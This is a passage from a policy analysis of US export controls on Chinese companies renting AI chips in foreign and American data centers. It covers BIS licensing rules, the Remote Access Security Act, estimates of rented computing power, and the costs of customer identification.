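Data centers that already have large Chinese tenants may not get a license in time. They must "obtain" one within 90 days of November 19, 2026, and under that wording, applying by the deadline is not enough. The government normally has 90 days to decide an application, not counting time spent waiting for the applicant's answers. If a data center took a month to gather the facts and applied on December 19, the government could take until March 19 to decide and still be within its limit, but the data center's deadline would have passed on February 17. Unless BIS works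 faster or extends the deadline, the data center would have to either cut the tenant off or risk its chip supply.

If no rule requires a license, BIS cannot solve the provider's problem by issuing one, but the provider can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, as the company behind the 2009 letter did. BIS aims to answer within 30 days, but that company wrote in October and heard back in January. A provider with a customer waiting may prefer to hire a lawyer to get a faster answer.

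A provider that ignores a license requirement risks a civil penalty of up to about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations carry a fine of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A provider that applies for a license and is refused loses a customer, but it knows that it can't legally provide the service.

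### When the customer's purpose decides the answer

Some older restrictions apply to services directly, so they cover a rental even if no chip moves. Section 744.6 of the EAR, which BIS mentioned in its 2009 opinion, restricts US persons' support for weapons work and, since 2021, for military-intelligence organizations in China, Russia and several other countries. "Support" includes performing any contract or service that the person knows may assist that work or those organizations.

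The term "U.S. person" covers companies organized in the United States, their foreign branches, anyone located in the country, and American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work. A Malaysian-owned provider is not a U.S. person, but an American engineer on its staff is. That engineer could need a license to run a cluster that the provider may operate without one. Freshfields notes that such restrictions can limit what a data center offers and how far Americans may be involved in it.

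The TPP threshold and the location of the chips do not matter under section 744.6. An American provider could need a license to rent eight chips in Virginia to a missile designer, even though section 744.24 would let it rent 10,000 chips in Virginia to an ordinary developer in Shanghai.

On May 13, 2025, the same day as its list of red flags, BIS published a policy statement applying these ideas to AI training. It covered models trained for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau when someone in the chain knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS warned that in such cases a license might be required to send chips to a foreign data center, to change the use of chips already there, or, for a US person, to support the training. It also warned foreign companies that they could be added to the Entity List for helping. Baker McKenzie's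 *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* calls these licensing requirements "catch-all controls", meaning that they depend on the use or user and can apply to otherwise unrestricted items.

The statement was guidance on existing rules and did not create a general ban on training models for Chinese companies. A provider that knew only its tenant's name and headquarters could not tell whether the warning applied. For example, two privately owned software companies in Hangzhou, neither on any list, might rent computing power. One is training a model to answer online shoppers' questions, while the other has a contract to find ships in satellite pictures for a military-intelligence unit. An identity check would give the same result for both, but only the second rental would need a license under these restrictions.

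A provider can't rely on ownership records alone to identify customers that do military work. A February 2026 letter to Senate leaders from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three other signatories cited a Georgetown University analysis of thousands of AI contracts from China's armed forces. Nearly three-quarters of the suppliers were civilian companies without state ownership ties.

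To learn a model's purpose, the provider has to ask what the model is for and who commissioned it, then compare the answers with procurement notices, job advertisements and the customer's own publications. This works best for a narrow project. A general language model can write product descriptions and also summarize intercepted messages, and its developer may not know during training who will buy it. If the developer signs a military-intelligence contract a year later, the provider did not know of that use when it supplied the earlier computing, but it would have to reconsider any service it was still providing.

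Broad accusations against a company create a harder case. The letter also cites a senior US official's allegation that DeepSeek has willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. An American provider that had read this would need to question DeepSeek closely. The allegation alone would not establish what a particular training run was for, but a provider that chose not to ask could have trouble denying that it knew.

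BIS can remove some of this doubt by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it directly that a transaction needs a license. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a paper from the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the military-intelligence controls and referred to sending or taking the models out of the United States. In response, Anthropic shut off access to the models. IAPS finds it unclear whether existing law lets the government restrict people who use a model over the internet and never receive a copy.

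The November rule avoids most of this difficulty because its license requirement for rentals depends mainly on headquarters and computing power. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it also means the rule applies to the company training a shopping assistant.

### Reporting a customer to the government

A provider that suspects a customer of military work may want to tell BIS, but the EAR do not impose a general duty to do so. Banks, by contrast, must report suspicious transactions, and federal law protects them from being sued for doing so.

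An American provider that voluntarily reports a customer to BIS may violate a privacy law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing over a network, a description that fits chip rental. Unless an exception applies, these companies may not knowingly give the government the contents of customers' files or records about those customers. The restriction on records applies only to disclosures to the government, so a provider could generally tell its chip supplier who a customer was, subject to any confidentiality agreement, but might break the law by volunteering the same name to BIS.

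The government can still demand a customer's name, address and payment details with a subpoena, which does not require a judge's approval. But officials have to know which provider to ask, and they may not know unless the provider can tell them about its suspicion. The act also allows disclosure with the customer's consent, so a provider could require every large chip customer to agree in advance that it may give identity and usage records to BIS. A customer's refusal would itself be useful information for the provider. Existing contracts may not include such consent, and it is awkward for a provider to ask for it after becoming suspicious.

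On June 26, 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act to deal with this obstacle. According to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report to the Commerce Department when they suspect that customers linked to US adversaries are misusing their services. Gottheimer said the bill would give companies "the legal clarity they need".

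Accounts of the bill differ on whether it would also compel companies to do anything. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) says the bill's text would require know-your-customer rules for US cloud companies, to find out whether certain foreign entities are using American data centers to train AI models. Moolenaar also said the bill would "require" companies to verify their users' identity. The two accounts are compatible if the bill makes the checks compulsory and reporting optional. Compulsory checks would matter a good deal in practice, because permission to report is of no use to a provider that has never checked its customers.

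Even with legal protection, many providers would have little reason to report a tenant worth $35 million a year, and the report could start an investigation of their own chip purchases. They do have some incentive, because BIS has said that useful information about another company's violations can count in the informant's favor if BIS later penalizes the informant. A provider may also report because it fears that a competitor, former employee or journalist will do so first. From voluntary reports, BIS would probably learn more about strange new accounts than about valued customers.

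Reporting a customer to BIS does not replace any license the provider needs for the rental. If no license is required, BIS may learn that a developer in Shanghai is renting chips in Virginia but have no general power to stop the rental.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS that missing power by amending the Export Control Reform Act to cover remote access as well as exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS could require licenses for remote access and penalize violations. Baker McKenzie notes that BIS could bring cases against both US and non-US parties. The bill sets no computing threshold and does not itself forbid any rental. Latham & Watkins explains that BIS would first have to write regulations specifying which items, customers and uses need a license.

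The House and Senate have quite different versions of the *Remote Access Security Act*. Representative Mike Lawler sponsored the House version, H.R. 2683, which passed by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026. Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025.

| Scope | House version | Senate version |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
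| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Service | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Infrastructure as a service |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Danger the Commerce Secretary must find | The use "could pose a serious risk" | The use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
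| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Senate version covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of the four countries, so it would apply to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary. Unlike section 744.24, it would not cover a developer in Venezuela or Belarus. Its examples of serious risk include training models that evade human control, carry out automated cyberattacks or help people make weapons of mass destruction. The list is not exhaustive, but a provider's lawyers could argue that an ordinary chatbot has demonstrated no such risk.

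The House version covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Under a negligence standard, a company can break a rule by failing to take reasonable care, even if it was not aware that a violation was highly probable. The definition does not make clear whether the user or the provider must be negligent. If it is the provider, a data center that rented 1,000 chips to Kranji without asking about its clients would be at greater risk of liability than under the EAR's usual knowledge test. The House version leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged.

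Neither version of the bill requires providers to identify their customers. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement, argues that closing the gap requires know-your-customer controls as well as a ban and enforcement powers. BIS would have to require identification by regulation, or providers would adopt it themselves to avoid violating a license requirement.

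### How the two versions define a cloud service

The Senate version takes its definition of infrastructure as a service from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under that definition, the customer rents processing, storage or networks and can run almost any software on them, including its own operating system. In what NIST calls "platform as a service", the provider manages the operating system and supplies the tools, and the customer supplies its own program. With "software as a service", the customer only uses the provider's finished application.

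IAPS criticizes the Senate definition because a company can also train an AI model through a managed platform. The Shanghai developer could upload its data and training program and let the provider start the machines. The same chips would do the same calculations, but the bill might not cover the service. A provider could even add a little management software to its rental service and call it a platform.

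To prevent this, IAPS proposes adding platform services to the definition, including managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. IAPS would keep the Senate's restriction to items on the Commerce Control List. The proposal closes an obvious loophole, but "operate" may cover more than IAPS intends. A customer who sends questions to a model on someone else's server could be said to operate it, although such access is normally software as a service.

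The House version of the bill already appears to cover software services. IAPS warns that this coverage could give BIS clear authority over access to American AI models, which would matter for cases like the Anthropic letter, but doesn't consider that reason enough to exclude software. Congress could use the bill to specify what BIS may and may not do about models, which might be better than having officials stretch the military-intelligence rules.

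### Objections from the industry's side

The published objections come mostly from law firms that advise technology companies. Crowell & Moring warns that the bill could "significantly disrupt" cloud companies' compliance systems. Latham & Watkins expects the compliance burden to increase, possibly substantially, and notes that BIS could extend its rules well beyond AI chips. Under the House version, a French engineer's use of American design software on a remote server could require a license if the Commerce Secretary found a serious enough risk.

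The bill's supporters answer that it only grants authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the other signatories of the February letter stress that it "does not create new export restrictions". That is accurate, but it won't reassure a company deciding whether to sign a five-year contract, which has to consider how BIS might use the authority in year three.

The senators have made some concessions to such worries. Their version has narrower definitions and a ten-year limit, and it would require Commerce to report within a year on privacy, compliance costs and licensing speed, after a public meeting with industry. Both versions would require Commerce to keep Congress informed about planned regulations and their economic effects. The House version states that BIS does not need the committees' approval.

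### What the act would add to the November rule

*Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025) illustrates the bill with a Chinese firm that wants to rent advanced chips in an overseas data center. Section 744.24 now covers much of that example. The bill would make the most difference in the United States, where BIS could require a license before a provider in Virginia let a developer in Shanghai use its chips, without having to determine that an export had occurred.

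With the act in force, BIS could also regulate whoever grants the access. The November rule leaves it unclear whether a reseller that never holds a server can be the party making a transfer. Under the act, BIS could require Kranji to get a license before giving its Shenzhen client a password. BIS could also directly prohibit continued service to Chinese tenants who were already in a data center, instead of threatening the data center's future chip supply.

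A rental license could depend on whether the customer is on the Entity List, which currently restricts the supply of items. The February letter cites a Financial Times report that iFlytek, a Chinese AI company on the Entity List, had accessed restricted Nvidia chips through cloud providers. BIS could forbid such a rental even if it involved only 50 chips.

The act would also strengthen BIS's legal position. McCormick's claim that BIS has "no authority to require a license" for remote access is too broad if it includes the military restrictions, and BIS has since found a way to regulate many rentals through its controls on the chips. But a company facing a penalty could argue that a server isn't transferred when a new tenant logs in. Express authority over remote access would make that argument much less useful.

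Both versions could still miss American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. For example, a Shanghai group could set up a Delaware company whose American engineers log in from California, train a model on chips in Virginia and send it to Shanghai. The House version covers access by a foreign person, and neither the Delaware company nor its engineers would qualify as one. The Senate version takes the company's Chinese parent into account but covers only access from outside the United States. The November rule also removed the controls on model weights, so sending the finished model abroad would not generally need a license.

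The bill has a difficult path through the Senate, where an earlier version stalled after the House passed it in September 2024. The current bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July 2026, according to Freshfields. The firm gave it "a meaningful chance" of becoming law and suggested the annual defense bill as one route. Lawler had already tried to attach the House version to a larger bill, apparently the defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026), but the two chambers still had to agree on a common text.

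The November rule may have made the matter seem less urgent. Moolenaar, who supports both bills, called the rule "an important step" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). If the Remote Access Security Act has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

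## How much of the remote-access gap identification closes

Chinese companies probably rent the equivalent of 700,000 to 1 million H100s from providers abroad. Few people outside those providers have seen the contracts, and the true figure could be much larger. Even the low end would add more than a third to the computing power Chinese companies own.

### What Chinese companies rent and what they own

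Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. A B200 counts as about 2.5. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the ChinaTalk newsletter, adds up the chips available to Chinese companies in this unit.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
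| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Lawful imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

Chinese companies own about 1.8 million chips (the last three rows). Renting adds about 56 percent to that total and is the largest single source.

The figures for imports and Chinese-made chips rest largely on company reports, but no such reports exist for rentals. ChinaTalk gave each known or suspected project a range of possible sizes and added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. It then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which adds up random values from the ranges many thousands of times. The biggest variable is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The multiplier is close to a guess because there is no data on undiscovered rentals. A single news story can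 also change this kind of estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro smuggling case became public.

In a companion article of the same name, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needs for its work, and also arrived at a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Corvino calls this method the less precise of the two. The match gives some support to the total, but it does not confirm the rental figure, because the same work could run on chips in Shanghai or in Johor.

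King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits on the amount Chinese companies rent. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million, and then the chips that American AI developers use, which left 11 million. A closer look at the smaller buyers reduced the upper limit to about 9 million that customers could rent. Chinese companies surely rent only a fraction of those. King's lower limit of 670,000 comes from published reports of actual rentals. King thinks the true figure is probably close to that if the reports are accurate, but it could be lower because some of the reported clusters may still be under construction.

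King calculates that 670,000 H100-equivalents would increase China's computing power by more than 60 percent, a figure IAPS repeats in its case for the Remote Access Security Act. The increase would be 37 percent using ChinaTalk's count of what Chinese companies own. King's percentage implies a lower count of about 1.1 million, perhaps because King includes fewer smuggled chips.

The H100-equivalent is also a crude unit. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although an H20 may be better than an H100 at running trained models. Huawei's chips may run slower in practice than advertised.

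A Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips inside one large cluster, sending the data beforehand and downloading the model afterward. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but this is mainly a problem for a training run spread across distant sites, such as Malaysia, Japan and Norway. For training, the size of the largest clusters therefore matters more than the total across all clusters.

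Better figures would have to come from the providers or the government. All four big American cloud companies declined to tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) noted that BIS did not quantify the problem when it announced the November rule.

### An illustrative calculation

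Suppose a restricted rental means one to a company that would need a license to buy the same chips. The share of those rentals that identification stops is then:

share stopped = share at providers bound by the duty × chance of correct identification × chance that identification leads to refusal

If 90 percent of restricted rentals are at providers that have to identify their customers, and the providers identify 80 percent of them correctly, the result depends entirely on whether the rental is lawful:

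Rental lawful: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0 = 0

Rental barred: 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72

Using ChinaTalk's median estimate, a ban would stop about 740,000 H100-equivalents of rentals and miss about 290,000. The inputs are invented, and the table shows how the results change with different ones.

| Situation | Bound by the duty | Identified | Refused | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental lawful | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
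| Rental barred | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Barred, with better identification | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Barred, but more providers escape the duty | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.48 |
| BIS licenses half of the identified rentals | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Barred, and customers hide or move | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.42 |

Under a ban, better identification raises the share stopped from 72% to 86%. Without a ban, better identification doesn't change that share, even if every provider identifies every customer.

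The law since November 2026 falls in between. Section 744.24 does not cover data centers in the United States, which lowers the first factor, and BIS decides license applications case by case, which lowers the third. If 70 percent of the rented computing power is at sites the rule covers, and BIS licenses a fifth of the rentals that providers identify, the rule stops 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45 percent, of the rented computing power. Nobody knows yet how many licenses BIS will grant, so this estimate could easily be wrong by half.

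The percentages should also refer to computing power, not customers. Suppose one restricted company rents 100,000 chips under its own name, and nine others rent 500 each through resellers. Providers that identify only the first have found 10 percent of the restricted customers but 96 percent of the chips. Since ByteDance and Tencent rented openly, identification may already have been above 80 percent by this measure before the rule, and only the third factor was near zero.

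### Why the factors are not independent

The multiplication is exact only if each factor describes the rentals left over from the previous one. The chance of refusal, for example, has to come from customers that providers have already identified. Separate averages can give the wrong answer because careful providers tend to be careful about everything. Suppose half of the rented chips are with providers that identify 95 percent of restricted customers and refuse all of those. The other half are with providers that identify 50 percent and refuse 40 percent of those. Multiplying the simple averages gives 0.725 × 0.7, or 0.51. The true share is higher:

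(0.5 × 0.95 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.58

A bigger problem is that requiring providers to refuse certain customers changes how both behave. ByteDance had no reason to hide from Oracle while the rental was lawful. Customers who would be refused if identified have a reason to use a front company or look for a provider that ignores the rule. Providers lose a sale when they identify such a customer, so their staff have less reason to look closely. Nearly all the documented cases date from before the rule, so they are a poor guide to how well identification will work under it.

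In the last row of the table, these reactions cut the share stopped from 0.72 to 0.42. They probably matter less for the largest tenants. A small software company can plausibly rent 500 chips for somebody else, but few companies other than ByteDance have a use for a $2.5 billion cluster, and any company renting one on ByteDance's behalf will have to explain where the money came from.

### Where a refused customer could go

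A refused customer may get its computing power elsewhere, so the share of rentals stopped overstates what Chinese companies lose. If they replaced 40 percent of the blocked computing power, the loss in the ban example would fall from 72 percent to about 43 percent.

Customers gain little by moving to a provider in another country, because section 744.24 applies to US-controlled chips wherever they are. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have been easier to avoid, since it covered only American providers. In a 2023 comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to less regulated countries. American companies might also transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. Under the November rule, a new owner would have the same duties as the old one.

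American data centers are a more promising alternative for these customers. Before the rule came out, Tan predicted that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States. Tan also thinks they have most likely preferred other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on its own soil. If so, the surveillance will deter only some of them. Little information is available about how much they rent in the United States now.

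Small rentals would work better for a startup than for ByteDance. To keep its planned 36,000 B200s under the threshold at every site, ByteDance would need about 108 unconnected data centers. Replacing all 740,000 H100-equivalents this way would take about 975 rentals just below the limit. Heim and Egan cited an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts, only a minority of which held AI chips. Rentals of this size could fit in smaller data centers, and the number of data centers has surely grown since 2023, but finding and managing hundreds of them would be expensive.

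Chinese companies could also buy chips with the US government's permission. BIS now considers H200 sales to China case by case, reportedly with a limit of 75,000 chips per customer, according to King. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so ten companies that each bought the maximum would have 750,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the ban in the example would stop. These sales would shrink the remote-access gap by letting companies buy more chips, rather than by making them rent fewer. In the spring of 2026, such orders were still in what ChinaTalk called "regulatory limbo", and Tan described Beijing's response to the offer as lukewarm.

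At ChinaTalk's estimated smuggling rate for 2025, smugglers would need more than two years to replace 740,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 were smuggled in total through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A rental ban would raise the price buyers are willing to pay, so the rate might increase. But Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, which makes them worth less than rented ones.

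Chinese-made chips are also scarce. ChinaTalk estimates their total at 904,000 H100-equivalents, over three-quarters of it from Huawei, and replacing the lost rentals would take about 80 percent more. Foreign data centers could install Chinese chips to avoid American rules, but Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips for export. The shortage may not last. The market for leased data center space in Southeast Asia is expected to grow 42 percent faster than elsewhere over the next five to seven years, and some operators there may come to prefer a supplier that requires less information from them.

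A ban would therefore probably deprive Chinese developers of a lot of computing power for at least a year or two. The longer-term effect depends mostly on Chinese chip production, which customer identification does not slow.

### Whether BIS can handle the work

According to Tan, assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, show that enforcing the hardware controls was already straining BIS's resources. Under the November rule, BIS must also process applications from data centers with Chinese tenants and from chip sellers shipping to five more countries. American companies that use the exemption for those countries must file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), which BIS staff then have to read.

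Suppose 200 data centers apply for licenses to keep their Chinese tenants, and each application takes an officer 40 hours of tracing owners and reading contracts. An officer works about 520 hours in 90 days, so BIS would need about 15 officers doing nothing else to complete the 8,000 hours of work in that time. The real numbers could be different, but an agency with little spare staff seems unlikely to do this properly by the February deadline.

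Understaffing at BIS can make the rule stricter or weaker in practice. If BIS is slow to decide, a data center may have to drop a tenant that BIS would eventually have approved. If BIS rarely investigates, a data center may risk keeping a tenant it knows is prohibited. Cautious providers will probably refuse too many customers, and careless ones too few.

BIS can reduce the work by starting with the largest tenants, because a few of them account for most of the known computing power. Tan suggests examining applications only for clusters big enough to train the most advanced models. This would leave out the small resellers, which are harder to check and individually less important.

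More staff would not solve every problem. In the Megaspeed case, officials already knew who the company was. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the investigation and that House Democrats want records on it.

### What identification is worth without a ban

The calculation counts only the rentals that identification stops, so it gives identification no value when rentals stay lawful. But identification would also measure the gap, which is ChinaTalk's main reason for wanting it. King's upper limit for the gap is 13 times the lower one. If the true figure is near 670,000, and most of that is in a few clusters in Malaysia, the government could deal with a handful of providers. If it is several million, the hardware controls have failed far more than officials have admitted,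 and pursuing individual clusters won't be enough.

Heim and Egan proposed that cloud companies report every six months how much computing power they had contracted to each region. This would cost little, because providers already have the billing records. But regional totals could be badly misleading, because Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, would probably count as a Singaporean customer. To prevent this, the reports would have to group customers by where their ultimate parent companies are headquartered. Resellers would also need to name their final users, and the government would have to avoid counting the same chips twice when both a data center and a reseller reported them.

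Customer records can also give investigators leads, such as chips that no tenant is paying for. Relying on these leads is risky because enforcement can be slow. In the Megaspeed case, BIS did not restrict the company until 17 months after its visit.

Deterrence is harder to assess, and nobody seems to have measured it. ByteDance would have no reason to avoid a lawful rental just because the provider records its name. A company doing military work might avoid one, because existing rules already restrict some of the services that providers can offer it. Identification may therefore deter a few of the customers that matter most, although they also have the strongest reasons to use a front company.

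The strongest argument for identifying customers before a ban is speed. Congress or BIS can change the third factor from 0 to 1 on the day a rule takes effect, but providers need months to trace the owners of their existing customers. A provider that has already traced them can cut off the accounts the ban covers within hours.

However, a quick cutoff prevents only future use. A developer that rents 2,000 H100s for a year gets about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations at 40 percent efficiency, somewhat more than the estimated amount used to train GPT-4. If the provider cuts off access at the end of that year, the developer still has the model it trained.

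### Barring rental or supervising it

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, wants the law to treat renting chips like buying them. When the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, he said it made cloud computing subject to export controls "just like physical chips", according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies*. In a committee statement welcoming the November rule, he said America's best AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in export controls, Tan reports.

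Their main argument is consistency. If a developer in Shanghai is dangerous with 2,000 chips in its own building, it is about as dangerous with 2,000 in Johor. Tan adds that, in bargaining, a license to buy chips slightly better than China's own is worth more to Beijing if Chinese companies cannot rent much better ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies and predicts that controlling it would require more customer identification.

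Heim and Egan made the best-developed case for allowing rental under supervision. They argued that once a chip reaches China, the United States can no longer control who uses it or for what, and a buyer can combine chips from many small orders into one large cluster. A cloud provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and can end access at any time. They argued that a blanket ban on rental would give up this control, push China to develop its own chips and send customers to less regulated providers. They recommended identifying large customers and, for now, barring only parties such as those on the Entity List from using large amounts of computing power.

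Their threshold for "large" was very different from the November rule's. It was 10²⁶ operations for training one model, the same figure as in the executive order of October 2023. Reaching it in 60 days would take at least 48,000 H100s. A tenant at BIS's current threshold of about 758 H100s would take more than ten years. INF Tech could have trained a model on its 2,304 rented Blackwell chips for more than a year before triggering the checks.

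The United States never tried this plan. The Commerce Department did not finish the identification rule it proposed in 2024. President Trump revoked the executive order that required AI developers to report their safety tests, and Heim and Egan had counted on those reports to warn the government of new dangers. From 2023 to 2026, Chinese companies could rent AI chips with no ban and little supervision. This period is therefore weak evidence about whether supervised rental would have worked, but it suggests that governments find it easy to put off the supervision.

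Their advice was also conditional. They wrote in December 2023 that existing models had not yet proven dangerous enough to justify strong restrictions, and that the government could expand the restrictions once a serious risk appeared. Models have become far more capable since then, so someone who accepted their argument in 2023 could support a much broader ban now. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview about the AI Diffusion Rule, Heim himself said that AI chips, unlike missiles, don't have to be near the people using them, because people can dial in remotely.

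Supporters of supervised rental also value the intelligence it might produce. Tan explains that US law allows the government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, which could help it learn how far Chinese developers have progressed. Tan considers it an open question how valuable this intelligence would be. It would come mainly from American providers such as Oracle, and much less from a Malaysian-owned company. Chinese developers also know about the law and can send their most sensitive work elsewhere.

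Tan also argues that the United States should hold back because it can cut off cloud access only once. Doing so early would give up the threat for a small gain, encourage China to replace American chips sooner, and risk retaliation. After BIS extended its restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies in 2025, China, which makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, restricted exports of rare earths. But the threat weakens as Chinese chips improve. The November rule has now carried out part of it, though the United States could still restrict domestic rentals and those below the threshold.

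The rule doesn't settle which side is right. In its press release, BIS said the rule would further align the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments, which sounds like Moolenaar's position. But case-by-case licensing would let BIS approve a rental to ByteDance on condition that the provider reports ByteDance's use every month, which is close to what Heim and Egan wanted. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the rule will effectively ban these rentals, which will also end the reports on them.

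### What identification costs providers and customers

Providers would lose money on the checks and on the customers they turn away. According to Tan, Nvidia argues that broad access to American chips ties foreign developers to American technology. Supporters of controls reply that this access helps Chinese competitors catch up with American AI companies and take their customers. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), an analysis from the think tank CSIS, also covers the effects on business and on competition with China.

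The cost of the checks depends heavily on how large a customer must be before the provider has to check it. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial companies in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion in 2022 on compliance with rules against financial crime. They expected cloud companies to spend far less, because banks have to check every customer while few cloud customers come close to 10²⁶ operations. The November threshold covers more customers but is still high enough to keep the cost modest. If a provider spends $50,000 on lawyers and a site visit for a contract worth $13 million a year, that is about 0.4 percent of the first year's revenue. A two-hour review costing $100 would take 5 percent of the annual revenue from a customer who spends $2,000 a year.

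Uncertainty adds to these costs. *Mind the Gap* (Powers 2026), also from CSIS, describes a Commerce Department that emphasizes enforcement while engaging less with industry, which makes compliance harder. Advice on the November rule may be especially hard to get because the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen such a case. A provider that cannot find out whether BIS counts its Chinese tenants together has to keep more records or turn away more business than the rule may require.

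Tan expects governments in Southeast Asia to object to losing revenue and to American rules for data centers on their territory. A provider in Johor could have to follow Malaysian privacy law while an American supplier demands its customers' names.

Giving a company's name and parent is a fairly small intrusion on customers compared with letting a provider inspect their programs. Heim and Egan therefore preferred to rely on billing records and the type of cluster a customer orders. They claimed that such controls would require no trade-off with privacy. This is slightly overstated, because they also wanted details of a customer's beneficial owners and key personnel, and wanted providers to share information about customers approaching the threshold.

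One proposal is for cloud providers to compare customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the names that appear on both lists. A provider in Japan could learn that its customer also rents from a provider in Norway. The method finds a match only if the customer uses the same identity with both providers. A developer with one front company in Tokyo and another in Oslo would not produce a match unless each provider had traced its customer to the same parent company.

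The November rule's exemption for recommender systems creates more of a privacy problem than the headquarters test does, because the provider has to know what the customer's programs are for. BIS could accept a signed declaration, which protects the customer's privacy but is easy to falsify, or expect technical monitoring, which some customers would refuse. It could also drop the exemption, but then Chinese shopping and video companies would need licenses for work that BIS considers harmless.
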